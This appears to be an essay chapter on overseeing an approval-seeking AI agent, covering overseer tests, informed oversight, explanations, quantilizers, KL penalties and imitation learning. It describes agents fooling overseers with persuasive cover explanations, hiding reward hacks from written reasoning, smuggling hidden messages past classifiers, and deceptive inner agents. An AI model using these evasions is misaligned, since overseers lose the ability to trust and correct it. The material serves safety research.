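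In a later discussion, Christiano described when a track record justifies trust. His example was the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who arrived at many theorems by intuition. If proofs keep confirming the intuitions, an observer can reasonably trust new ones. The record fits equally well with the intuitions being true only when somebody can check them, but that hypothesis is usually less plausible to begin with. This reasoning is unsafe if the source of the statements has goals of its own and has been telling the truth to earn trust that it will later exploit. To rule that out, the overseer needs to know what is happening inside the source.

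### Tests that an overseer could apply

Hugh can't know all the consequences of an action, so designers who want to use the rule need a narrower test that he can carry out. There are at least four candidates.

| Test | How Hugh applies it | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | He writes down what he expects to happen and rejects the action if a trial run turns out differently | Harm in anything he didn't think to predict |
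| Agreement | Several people rate the action separately, and he rejects it if their ratings differ | Flaws that people in general overlook |
| Completion | Arthur stops partway through describing a plan, and Hugh has to work out the rest | Harm in the part Arthur has already described |
| Expectation | He rejects anything he would not expect a competent assistant to do | Harmful actions that look routine |

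The prediction test is only as reliable as the measurements it uses. Suppose Arthur proposes a new mail filter, and Hugh predicts that he will get fewer complaints about lost messages. Hugh's prediction comes true in the trial, but only because the filter also deletes the complaints.

Agreement between raters is most useful when they make different mistakes. If three people each miss 20% of flaws, and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.8% of flaws. If instead 10% of flaws are invisible to everyone and each rater independently misses a ninth of the rest, each person still misses 20% overall, but all three miss about 10.1%. A search for highly rated actions will tend to find actions with flaws that nobody sees, so the failure rate may be higher in practice.

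One participant in the discussion of Christiano's work suggested testing agreement between models instead of people. The designers split the human ratings into 30 parts, train a model on every possible combination of 10 parts, and reject an action if any model rates it unacceptable. Up to 20 wrong ratings can do little damage, because even if each is in a different part, 10 parts contain none, and one model was trained on only those 10. There are about 30 million combinations, so the suggestion illustrates a principle and isn't a practical design. It also can't catch a problem that none of the ratings are relevant to.

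The completion test checks whether Hugh can follow the plan's logic, not just read each line. However, he may pass it without understanding every earlier step. For example, if Arthur's third step gives an outside company access to Hugh's calendar, Hugh may still be able to work out steps six to ten without knowing what the third step does.

The expectation test resembles a method in robotics known as explicable planning. The robot keeps a model of the plan that a human observer expects, $\pi_H$, and chooses the plan $\pi$ that minimises

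$$\text{cost}(\pi) + \alpha \, d(\pi, \pi_H)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the two plans differ, and $\alpha$ sets how much extra cost the robot accepts to avoid surprising the observer. This can make a robot easier to work alongside, but an expected action can still be bad. For example, an observer may see nothing unusual when the robot pays a forged invoice, because it looks much like paying a real one.

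Several tests together should catch more accidents than any one of them, because they miss different things. Combining them helps less against a search that takes all of the tests into account, since it needs to find only one harmful action that passes them all.

### Knowing what the agent knows

Hugh's ratings can contain mistakes without giving Arthur a reason to act badly. The problem arises when Arthur can predict the mistakes. *Informed oversight* describes the condition that would solve it: the overseer's rating must be an efficient estimate of the action's value relative to the agent. In other words, nothing the agent knows should help it predict which way the rating is wrong. If $K$ is everything Arthur knows, and $U(a)$ is again the value of an action given that knowledge, the condition is

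$$\mathbb{E}[V(a) \mid K] = U(a) \quad \text{for every } a \in A$$

As far as Arthur can tell, the action with the highest expected rating is then also the best action.

Say Hugh needs a roofer and would rate hiring the first of two firms 0.7 and the second 0.6. Both ratings may be wrong, but if Arthur knows no more than Hugh, it can't do better than to hire the first firm. If Arthur has read that the first firm lost its licence, it can predict that 0.7 is too high. It still gets more approval for hiring that firm, unless Hugh learns about the licence too. Hugh would say he understands the action "hire this roofer", so rejecting actions he doesn't understand wouldn't prevent the hire.

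Sometimes the overseer lacks information about how the agent arrived at an action. Christiano gives the example of an agent that is supposed to produce original paintings. An overseer who sees only the finished picture may not be able to tell that the agent copied it. If the agent looked up other pictures in an external memory, the overseer can check which ones. It is much harder to check whether the agent memorised a picture during training, because the information is then spread across the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

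Dai suggested that the overseer might be at a disadvantage because the agent has learned from all the past training data, while the overseer starts afresh with each action. If so, giving the overseer access to the same data might help. Christiano agreed that this is one reason the problem isn't obviously impossible, but he saw no guarantee that the overseer's own methods would find everything the agent had learned from the data.

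Even an overseer who could read all the agent's thoughts might miss a problem. As one commenter pointed out, a thought that has nothing to do with the overseer could happen to trigger a flaw in the evaluation. Training would reinforce the thought because it scored well. The agent would have no plan to deceive anyone, and its stated reasons could be sincere.

Another commenter replied that the overseer should examine the training history as well as the finished agent. A stronger overseer could find the point where the flaw began and retrain the model from just before it. If the overseer was merely unsure about some part of the model, developers could retrain it to be more transparent. This remedy does not work if the flaw makes the overseer confident that everything is fine and nothing suspicious happened during training.

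### Explanations attached to actions

Arthur could share what he knows with Hugh by explaining each proposal. Christiano once argued in detail for using explanations in systems that learn by imitating people. His example is an AI that learns the board game Go by predicting human moves. A "ladder" in Go is a long chase that a stone elsewhere on the board can spoil. Strong players avoid ladders that won't work, so an AI could watch many games without seeing one and would have trouble learning why the distant stone matters. It can learn the connection much faster if the players explain their moves.

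In Christiano's scheme, the AI occasionally outputs a move and a justification without playing the move. A human supplies a move and justification for the same position, and an evaluator tries to tell which pair came from the human. The AI trains to make this as hard as possible. The justifications let the evaluator give a low score to a complicated move that serves no goal a human would claim to have. They may also reveal mistakes, such as when the AI abandons a group of stones because it wrongly thinks they are lost.

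Christiano also described a version with two players, in which one proposes a move and the other, a critic, looks for problems with it. Each player tries to behave as a human would in that role. The evaluator reads the whole exchange and then guesses which players were human, without scoring the argument. After training, the system uses the proposer's move and doesn't need the critic.

The AI in these schemes is scored on how closely its explanations resemble a human's. An approval-directed agent has a reason to look for persuasive explanations, because its score depends on how much Hugh likes them.

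One participant in the exchange with Dai described an agent with a harmful objective. The agent searches for a plan that serves this objective but also looks good to the overseer when paired with a normal explanation, and it outputs both. The overseer asks for a rationale and gets one that makes sense, so rejecting confusing actions does not help. The participant compared this to lobbying and to spy films.

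Dai answered that lobbyists and spies usually know more than the people they deceive and have more time to think, whereas under amplification the overseer sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power. Dai also thought that training should remove the harmful objective. A similar agent that cared slightly more about looking good and slightly less about the harmful objective would earn higher ratings, so continued training would favour such changes until the objective disappeared.

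The other participant agreed that this should happen in theory but said that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee it in practice. Dai's argument also assumes that the two agents get different ratings. If several plans tie for Hugh's top rating, the agent can choose among them by its harmful objective, as it could with a fixed list, and training would not push it to change. Dai agreed that a much more powerful agent would be unsafe, though for a different reason: optimising hard to look good would eventually expose faults in the overseer's evaluation.

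Christiano raised two further objections to relying on explanations. First, the overseer may need to hear why an action is bad, and an agent defending its own proposal has no incentive to explain that. He thought this problem led towards debate, in which a second AI system argues the other side, though it remains uncertain whether debate works. Second, the agent may know something through complicated patterns in its training data that no short explanation can convey.

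Christiano suggested rewarding the agent for informative explanations as well as for good actions. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, William Saunders points out that under this scheme the agent does better by keeping quiet when an honest explanation would lower the action's rating. The agent may also choose a mediocre action because it is easy to explain.

Saunders proposes an overseer who remembers past explanations. In simplified notation, the agent's reward for its action $a_t$ and explanation $e_t$ on occasion $t$ is

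$$R_t = V(a_t \mid e_1, \dots, e_{t-1}) + I(e_t \mid e_1, \dots, e_{t-1})$$

The first term is the overseer's rating of the action after reading all the earlier explanations but before reading the new one. The second is a reward for whatever the new explanation adds to what the overseer already knew.

Suppose Hugh would rate a deceptive action 0.9 if he didn't understand it and 0.2 if he did, an explanation of it is worth 0.3, and an honest alternative is worth 0.6. If Hugh reads the explanation before rating the action, the agent gets 0.5 for explaining the deception and 0.9 for keeping quiet. Under Saunders's rule, it gets 1.2 for explaining and 0.9 for keeping quiet, so it explains. The next time the agent proposes the same action, Hugh understands the deception and gives it 0.2, with nothing for the explanation, so the honest action is the better choice at 0.6.

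Each action is a separate episode and the agent maximises only the reward for that episode, so it has no reason to save the explanation for later. However, the scheme rewards each bad action once, which would be dangerous if Arthur carried the action out. This kind of training therefore makes most sense for proposals that Hugh can study without anyone acting on them.

Saunders lists other limits. Training is harder when the agent earns a reward for each type of explanation only once. An agent may also learn to carry out a deception before it learns to explain it well, and the overseer can't detect the deception in the meantime. The method doesn't protect against deceptions that the agent can't explain in a way that applies to similar cases.

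### Punishing the stated reason

Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers a rationale to inspect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The model wrote about shortcuts less often but didn't necessarily take fewer.

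Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the use of hacking-related terms fell by 61% during training, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If those solution features track the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became about 126 by the end, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

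The result is awkward for an overseer who rejects actions with a suspicious rationale, because a low rating gives the agent a reason to drop the action but also a reason to keep it and change the rationale. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Hugh could follow the same policy by using Arthur's reasoning only to block actions, without counting the blocks in Arthur's training score. He would lose some of the benefit if he later chose the versions of Arthur that he had blocked least often, because that would again favour versions that hide their reasons.

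Models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning. Cheng reported in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro still had stronger control over its written reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring it did not exist yet. An overseer should be more cautious about relying on a model's reasoning when the model can easily shape it.

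### How well overseers judge what they see

The rule also depends on Hugh noticing when he does not understand something. The 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* provided early evidence on this. Its human evaluators had three to ten minutes to check each answer. After the models' RLHF training, the share of wrong answers the evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18.3 points on programming problems.

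In the programming experiments, the trained models wrote code that was harder to read, and an evaluator who rejected unreadable code would have rejected some of it. But the models also wrote incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators had predicted what these programs would do and confirmed their predictions, so the programs would have passed the prediction test.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system grows. They had language models of different strengths play games in which one side oversees the other. They described the models' general ability with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about 10 games in 11.

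They then used these results to estimate how well a chain of overseers would work, with each trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one until the chain reaches the strongest. This resembles the repeated amplification that Christiano proposes. With a total gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for finding a backdoor hidden in code and 9.4% for a war game. All four estimates were lower for larger gaps.

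The backdoor game is the closest to Hugh's position, since the overseer has to find a hidden flaw in code it can read in full. The overseers' low success rate applies to code in which a stronger model was trying to hide a backdoor, so it does not imply that 90% of an ordinary agent's code would contain an undetected one. Hugh could also do better than these overseers by rejecting any code he finds hard to follow, but he would then reject more honest code too. The estimates are most relevant when a search has already favoured proposals that hide their flaws. Being able to read the whole proposal then gives a much weaker overseer only limited protection.

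## Limiting the agent to human-like actions

Designers could limit Arthur to letters that a human secretary might have written. This should reduce both kinds of error. Hugh has rated many ordinary letters, so the approval model would rarely have to extrapolate. Human secretaries also rarely search for the letter that would get the highest rating. They consider a few drafts at most and write to get something done, so few of their letters contain anything designed to fool Hugh.

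The number of fraudulent letters the agent would write depends on whose behaviour the designers model. A model of everything people write online would also reproduce the letters of fraudsters, while a model of one secretary whom Hugh trusts would produce far fewer of them. Either model gives the designers a base distribution $D$, which assigns each action the probability that the chosen human would take it. The simplest way to stay close to $D$ is to draw one action from it and carry it out, without using ratings.

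### Copying the human

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a "copycat" agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". For example, it won't plot to take over the world unless its user would in its place.

Christiano thinks two obvious problems with this approach are manageable. First, Hugh is never literally in Arthur's situation, but he can produce training data by operating the system by remote control, so that his outputs have the same format as Arthur's. Second, Hugh may be bad at the task, in which case he can do it with help from an existing AI system, and Arthur can learn to copy the two of them working together.

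The serious problem is that machines and people have different abilities, so most agents can't copy a person exactly. Christiano's example is a robot that learns from a human how to stack blocks. The human succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to succeed, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the human does.

A standard measure of the gap between the robot's behaviour $R$ and the human's behaviour $H$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

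$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R \,\|\, H) = \sum_x R(x) \ln \frac{R(x)}{H(x)}$$

When the robot is at work, each trial gives an observer this much evidence, on average, that it isn't the human. A robot that always fails has a divergence of ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The human never succeeds slowly, so $H(x)$ is zero for a slow success, and a robot that slowly stacks the blocks even once in a million trials has an infinite divergence. The robot therefore minimizes the divergence by failing every time.

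The result is the same under other natural measures. A robot that always fails has the best chance of doing what the human does in any given trial and is the hardest to distinguish from the human. A little variety in the human's behaviour hardly helps. If the human takes 10 seconds in one trial out of a thousand, the best mimic matches the human's ratio of 50 failures to each slow success, so it stacks the blocks about 2% of the time.

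Hugh wants the robot to succeed slowly, which he never does himself. Christiano concludes that copying doesn't guarantee that the agent will do only what its user would do, and that users wouldn't want such a guarantee. The result depends on how the system approximates a goal it can't reach.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, generalizes this point, arguing that imitating someone exactly is harder than surpassing their skill. Building a Go program whose play a scholar can't tell from the master Shuusaku's is harder than building one that beats him. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but needs pencil and paper to imitate one. Eli, a reader commenting on the passage, explains that there are many ways to be as skilled as someone and perhaps only one way to be indistinguishable from them.

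This argument is about perfect copies, but Arthur needs to resemble Hugh only in the ways that matter for safety. Somebody then has to specify those ways. The KL divergence scores a slow success as worse than a collapsed pile because nobody has specified that speed is unimportant.

### Choosing at random from the best human-like actions

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a compromise between copying and maximising. As summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by how good they look and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q$ = 1%, Arthur could draw 10,000 letters from the model of the secretary, rank them by predicted rating and send one of the top 100 at random.

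Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, gives a formal definition. Actions below the cut-off get probability zero. Actions above it keep their relative probabilities, which the quantilizer divides by $q$ so that they add up to 1. An action exactly at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over, which is never more than its full share. So for every action,

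$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ does. The quantilizer's expected harm is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}$$

If 1 in 10,000 human-like actions is catastrophic and $q$ is 1%, the risk is at most 1% per decision. This holds however bad the approval model is, because even if it gives every catastrophic action the top rating, those actions make up only 1% of the top 1%. With those ratings, an agent that took the highest-rated action would choose a catastrophic one every time.

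The same bound applies to overrating, and it can help Arthur choose $q$. Suppose that his predictions overrate human-like actions by 0.002 on average, and that the average predicted rating is 0.9 for the top 1% of these actions and 0.8 for the top 10%. With $q$ = 1%, the average overrating is at most 0.2, so the true value is at least 0.7 on average. With $q$ = 10%, the average overrating is at most 0.02, so the true value is at least 0.78 on average, which is a better guarantee even though Arthur is less selective.

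Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee than quantilizing if all you know about the true costs is that the base distribution has a bounded expected cost. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of her work. Carey shows that which strategy has the best guarantee depends on the direction of the errors in the ratings. If the ratings can underrate actions without limit but can overrate them only by a fixed amount, either plain maximising or plain copying has the best guarantee. If there is no limit in either direction, only copying has a guarantee.

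Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to hop forwards but rewarded it for leaning forwards. In another, a car had to reach the top of a hill but was rewarded for being far to the right. The third was a pinball game in which players could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, the agent that maximised the faulty reward exploited it and did badly on the real task. The quantilizers always did better than the maximiser, but they clearly beat plain copying only on the hopping task, with $q$ = 1%, and did somewhat worse than copying on the other two. These experiments are weak evidence about the theorem, because pinball was the only task for which the theory gave any guarantee. The quantilizers also learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games, so they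 only approximated the distribution that the theorem assumes.

### Many decisions

If Arthur makes 100 decisions and each independently carries the full 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. Someone who copied the secretary would have a 1% chance over the same 100 decisions. To keep the bound for all 100 decisions at 5%, Arthur would have to choose from the top 20% of actions each time.

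Decisions that build on one another are riskier, because individually ordinary actions can add up to a plan that no human would carry out. Suppose a harmful plan consists of ten emails, and the secretary would send each one 1% of the time after sending those before it. The secretary would send all ten about once in $10^{20}$ tries. But a quantilizer with $q$ = 1% would send all ten if each email had the top rating at its step.

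As with a fixed list, Arthur wouldn't aim for such a plan, but a consistent bias in the ratings could lead him to one by accident. For example, Hugh may slightly overrate any email that saves him from making a decision. Each email would look like something a good secretary might send, but after a year of them, suppliers and colleagues might be used to dealing with Arthur alone.

Arthur could instead rank whole plans and draw one from the top 1%. The ten-email plan then has a probability of at most $10^{-18}$. Arthur also gains less, because he selects from the top 1% once instead of ten times. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version that chooses a policy, which is a rule for acting over many steps. It replaces the unknown harm from one action with an unknown penalty in the reward for each step. Its algorithm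 finds the best such policy in polynomial time, so computing power isn't the main obstacle.

Quantilizers have another advantage over agents that aim only for "good enough" results. Such an agent might build a maximiser to do the work, since a maximiser's results would certainly be good enough. A quantilizer will rarely do this if a human would rarely do it.

### Best-of-n sampling

It is easier to draw $n$ actions from $D$ and take the one with the highest predicted rating, as in the best-of-N experiments described earlier. An action can be chosen only if it appears in the sample, so no action becomes more than $n$ times as likely as it is under $D$. If 1 in 10,000 human-like actions is catastrophic, the best of 100 is catastrophic at most 1% of the time, which is the same bound as for a quantilizer with $q$ = 1%.

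For years, researchers calculated the KL divergence between the best-of-$n$ agent and the base distribution as

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 3.6 nats for $n$ = 100. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample has two possible answers, each with probability ½. The best of $n$ is the worse answer only if all $n$ draws produce it, which has probability $1/2^n$. However large $n$ is, the divergence stays below ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so unlikely that the sample hardly ever contains the same one twice, as with long texts.

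Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of $n$ draws beats a single draw at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, when both are judged by the ratings used to choose the best one. This maximum is 91% for $n$ = 10 and 99% for $n$ = 100. Increasing $n$ from 10 to 100 therefore raises the maximum win rate by only about 8 percentage points, while the bound on the risk of catastrophe becomes ten times higher.

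### Penalising divergence

Developers of language models usually put the limit into training. They reward the model for high ratings and subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[\hat V(a)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, D)$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the agent closer to $D$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the solution, in which the agent takes each action with probability proportional to

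$$D(a)\, \exp\!\big(\hat V(a)/\beta\big)$$

The base distribution acts as a prior, and the ratings act as evidence. If $D(a)$ is zero, no rating can make the agent take that action. But the ratings can make a rare action common, and *GARDO* (2025) points out that when two outputs are equally likely under the base model, the ratings alone determine which is more likely under the trained model. A penalty can't favour an honest letter over a fraudulent one if both are equally likely under the human model.

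Suppose that one human-like action in a million would exploit a flaw in the approval process, and that the approval model gives it a score of 1 and every other action a score of 0.5. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the agent takes the bad action about once in 6,700 decisions. With $\beta$ = 0.05 it does so 2.2% of the time, and with $\beta$ = 0.025, 99.8% of the time. A designer who loosens the penalty in small steps might see nothing wrong until just before the agent starts taking the bad action almost every time.

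The choice of measure matters as much as the strength of the limit. Take the quantilizer with $q$ = 1%, calculate how far it is from $D$ by several measures, and then let another agent go exactly as far as the quantilizer by each one. If 1 in 10,000 human-like actions is catastrophic, the agent's risk can be as high as:

| What the designers limit | Quantilizer's own level | Highest possible risk of catastrophe |
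|---|---|---|
| The factor by which any action becomes likelier | 100 | 1% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 49.5 | 10% |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 57% |
| Total variation distance | 0.99 | 99% |

KL divergence averages the logarithms of the factors by which action probabilities change, so it increases little when one action becomes thousands of times likelier. Chi-squared divergence averages the squares of these factors, so large ones increase it much more. Total variation distance only adds up how much probability has moved, regardless of how unlikely an action was to begin with. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent under a total variation limit raises the probability of an action only if it considers the action optimal. If the agent's reward is wrong at the extremes, this is the worst possible way to use the deviation the limit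 allows.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes a replacement for best-of-N sampling that uses the chi-squared limit. The designer sets the amount of sampling and the strength of the limit separately, so drawing more samples doesn't have to increase exploitation of the reward model. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) explains that under this limit an action's probability grows in proportion to its rating instead of exponentially, which is more cautious. It also stresses that any such method depends on the base model producing good answers reasonably often. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) applies the theory to robots that plan with rewards learned from human preferences, and derives a threshold for when the planner shouldn't search at all.

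Experiments mostly show that these limits help but are hard to set. In tests on image generators, *iADD* (2026) found that a KL penalty reduced reward hacking, but the penalised model still did worse than the paper's own method without a penalty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that under a strong penalty, the agent can do nearly as well as possible only when the base policy or the reward is already good, while under a weak one it exploits errors in the reward.

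A distance from the base model, in nats, that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained three sizes of the language model Pythia without a penalty for leaving the base model, and measured how far they moved. The models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved away steadily without immediately collapsing, but the one with 2.8 billion severely over-optimised its reward at similar distances. With a KL penalty, training stayed stable on the largest model, which moved only a short distance.

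The path a model takes during training can matter as well as how far it ends up from the base model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studied training in stages, where the current model replaces the base model as the reference point at the start of each stage. In theory, $k$ stages with penalty $\beta$ should give the same result as one stage with penalty $\beta/k$. In the experiments, the learned reward was about the same, but the true reward was significantly higher with stages. However, each reset also moves the reference point away from human behaviour, so the penalty no longer tightly limits the total distance from the original human model.

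*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers have to combine limits on drift with better rewards, because optimising less doesn't fix an unreliable reward. Christiano similarly thinks designers have to repair the overseer's weaknesses anyway.

### Meeting halfway

None of these limits solves the block-stacking problem. If Hugh never stacks the blocks slowly, a quantilizer never does either, and a KL penalty rules it out. Christiano's solution is for Hugh to stack the blocks in 10 seconds too, so that the robot can copy him.

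He turns this into a game with three players. Hugh always performs the task and, within that constraint, tries to make his behaviour look like Arthur's. Arthur knows nothing about the task and tries only to make his behaviour look like Hugh's. Eva, a classifier, sees what each of them did and tries to tell whose behaviour is whose. She has to be good enough to distinguish success at the task from failure.

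At first, Eva can recognise Hugh by his speed, so he slows down. She can still recognise Arthur by his failures, so he has to learn to succeed. The game continues until one of the players is stuck. If Eva can no longer tell Hugh and Arthur apart, Arthur must be succeeding, because Hugh always succeeds and Eva would notice if Arthur failed.

The method works for tasks within what Christiano calls the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities, which can exclude tasks that both can do. Suppose both have to cross a room, but Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl. Eva can always tell them apart by how they move, so crossing the room is outside the intersection. More exactly, training fails if Eva can learn to divide the successful ways of doing the task into a "Hugh" group, none of which Arthur can find, and an "Arthur" group, none of which Hugh can find.

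Hugh therefore needs to know how Eva distinguishes him from Arthur. In a video game, Hugh might sometimes collect a star that Arthur can't learn to collect. Eva learns that whoever collects a star is human, and Arthur may ruin his score by chasing stars when he could otherwise have matched Hugh's score. If Hugh can inspect Eva's rule, he stops collecting stars, and she has to find another difference. Inspecting the rule is easy if it is a short list of weighted features and difficult if it is a large neural network. Hugh may need AI assistants to understand the rule or to move the way Arthur does.

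After training, Arthur usually acts without interruption. Now and then, the system pauses before carrying out his action $x$. Hugh studies the situation without seeing $x$, asks Eva what she would find suspicious, and chooses his own action $x'$. Eva then guesses which action is Arthur's. If she is right, she gets 1 and Arthur gets −1, and if she is wrong, the payoffs are reversed. Arthur never knows whether a decision will lead to a pause, so he does best by always choosing an action that could pass for Hugh's.

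No player is rewarded for changing the outside world. Only Hugh has goals there, and he pursues them with human judgement. Arthur also gains nothing from an action that Hugh would overrate, because nobody rates his actions. Christiano adds that Hugh is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so if Eva can recognise catastrophic consequences, she will treat them as a sign that the action was Arthur's.

This protection is only as good as Eva's ability to classify actions. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* applies the cat-picture problem to games of this kind. If the imitator hides messages in its pictures and the classifier can't detect them, the imitator still gets a perfect score. The game would then be safe only if Arthur had no reason to add a message, and the scoring neither creates nor removes such a reason.

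That article's alternative is to have the imitator assign a probability to each possible answer and to score it by the probability it gave the human's actual answer. The imitator gains nothing from hidden messages, because the human's answers contain none. However, poor performance is harder to notice. A classifier can immediately detect an imitator that fails to solve a Sudoku that humans always solve, but a low probability score might just mean that human answers are hard to predict. An agent that can do the task efficiently also may not be able to assign these probabilities efficiently.

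### Whether a good imitator could be dangerous

All of these methods rely on a learned model of a human behaving like a human. David Krueger questioned this assumption in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). A flexible model that learns to imitate human decisions will probably learn something like the planning process behind them, but it may not learn that process exactly. For example, the human might plan only a few months ahead, while the model learns to plan without any time limit. The model's decisions could match the human's in training and then become dangerous, because a planner with no time limit has reasons to acquire power. Krueger was unsure how much this matters. He noted that small mistakes may be harmless and that developers could choose models that are unlikely to learn planning.

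Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to this argument and five others. They start from the observation that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would then let it die out. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human and easy to tell from a real one, but an advanced imitator should imitate humans well. Anyone who expects an advanced imitator to do both therefore needs a careful argument.

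Cohen and Hutter disagree with Krueger, arguing that human planning doesn't look like unlimited planning. Even very thorough people, such as engineers who spend years making chips smaller, behave differently from an agent that would take over the world to be sure of success. The imitator's model also has to fit all its data at once. A model in which people plan like humans in most situations and optimally in a few special ones is more complicated than one in which they always plan like humans. If a small change to the wrong model gives a better fit, training should make that change.

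Yudkowsky argues that an imitator that can simulate a person reasoning about means and ends must contain that ability, which could then pursue ends of its own. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. It produces a plan, but something else has to carry the plan out. When the imitator simulates a person who plans to buy computers, it uses the plan to predict that person's next word, without sending any emails or spending any money.

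A third argument comes from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive systems. Training might produce an imitator that contains an agent with its own goals. This agent would imitate well during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter object that during training, such an agent could do nothing useful except approve the output of the part that does the imitating. A component that always gives the same answer is redundant, so training would gradually put its parameters to better use. They are less sure of this reply than of their others because it depends on how the network is built, and the argument needs more care if the same parameters both imitate and approve.

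These replies seem strong for agents that copy ordinary people in ordinary situations, but weaker when the demonstrator is Hugh with a team of powerful AI assistants, since what humans have never done is a much poorer guide to what that team might do. They also don't cover what a person would do after suddenly gaining enormous power, because there is no data on that. An imitator is unlikely to gain such power by copying people who never had it, but someone might give it control of something important.

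### Unfamiliar situations

Cohen is also the lead author of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The two papers are compatible because the first is about an agent that only imitates, and the second is about one that maximises a reward while staying close to an imitator. A good imitator may give some inhuman behaviour a probability of one in a million. If it only draws from its own predictions, it will almost never act that way, but a maximiser will look for that behaviour and make it common.

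The theorem in the second paper concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to simpler ones. Suppose some simple event has never happened, such as Hugh getting more than a thousand messages in one day. The imitator's data then fit "people act like this" and "people act like this until Hugh gets more than a thousand messages in a day, and then they maximise reward" equally well. The second explanation is longer by $\Delta$ bits, which describe the event, the reward and a search for good plans. The imitator therefore gives it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times as much weight as the first, and no past observation can lower that ratio.

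If an agent under a KL limit switches to the second explanation when the event occurs, its KL divergence rises by about $\Delta$ bits, or 0.69$\Delta$ nats. If $\Delta$ were 30, the increase would be about 21 nats. This increase happens only once, however long the agent goes on maximising, and it is no larger even though the humans in the data would never have behaved that way.

More data helps surprisingly little. It makes the imitator more accurate, but it raises the penalty for switching only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

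The paper also reports an experiment with a language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student in a conversation. The agent, which started from the same model, played the teacher and got a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive each of the student's replies sounded. Its KL budget for the whole conversation was either 10 or 20 nats.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Because the conversation had a fixed length, the agent could collect many more rewards by staying silent than by writing kind messages. It used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time.

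A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly ignore a student who says "I didn't want to bother you". The agent therefore stayed close to the model of human writers but was probably further from real humans. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained model's over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

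In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before and the 20-nat agent was silent more often, even though both had fewer nats per word. Developers who set a limit per word may therefore be allowing much more than they think.

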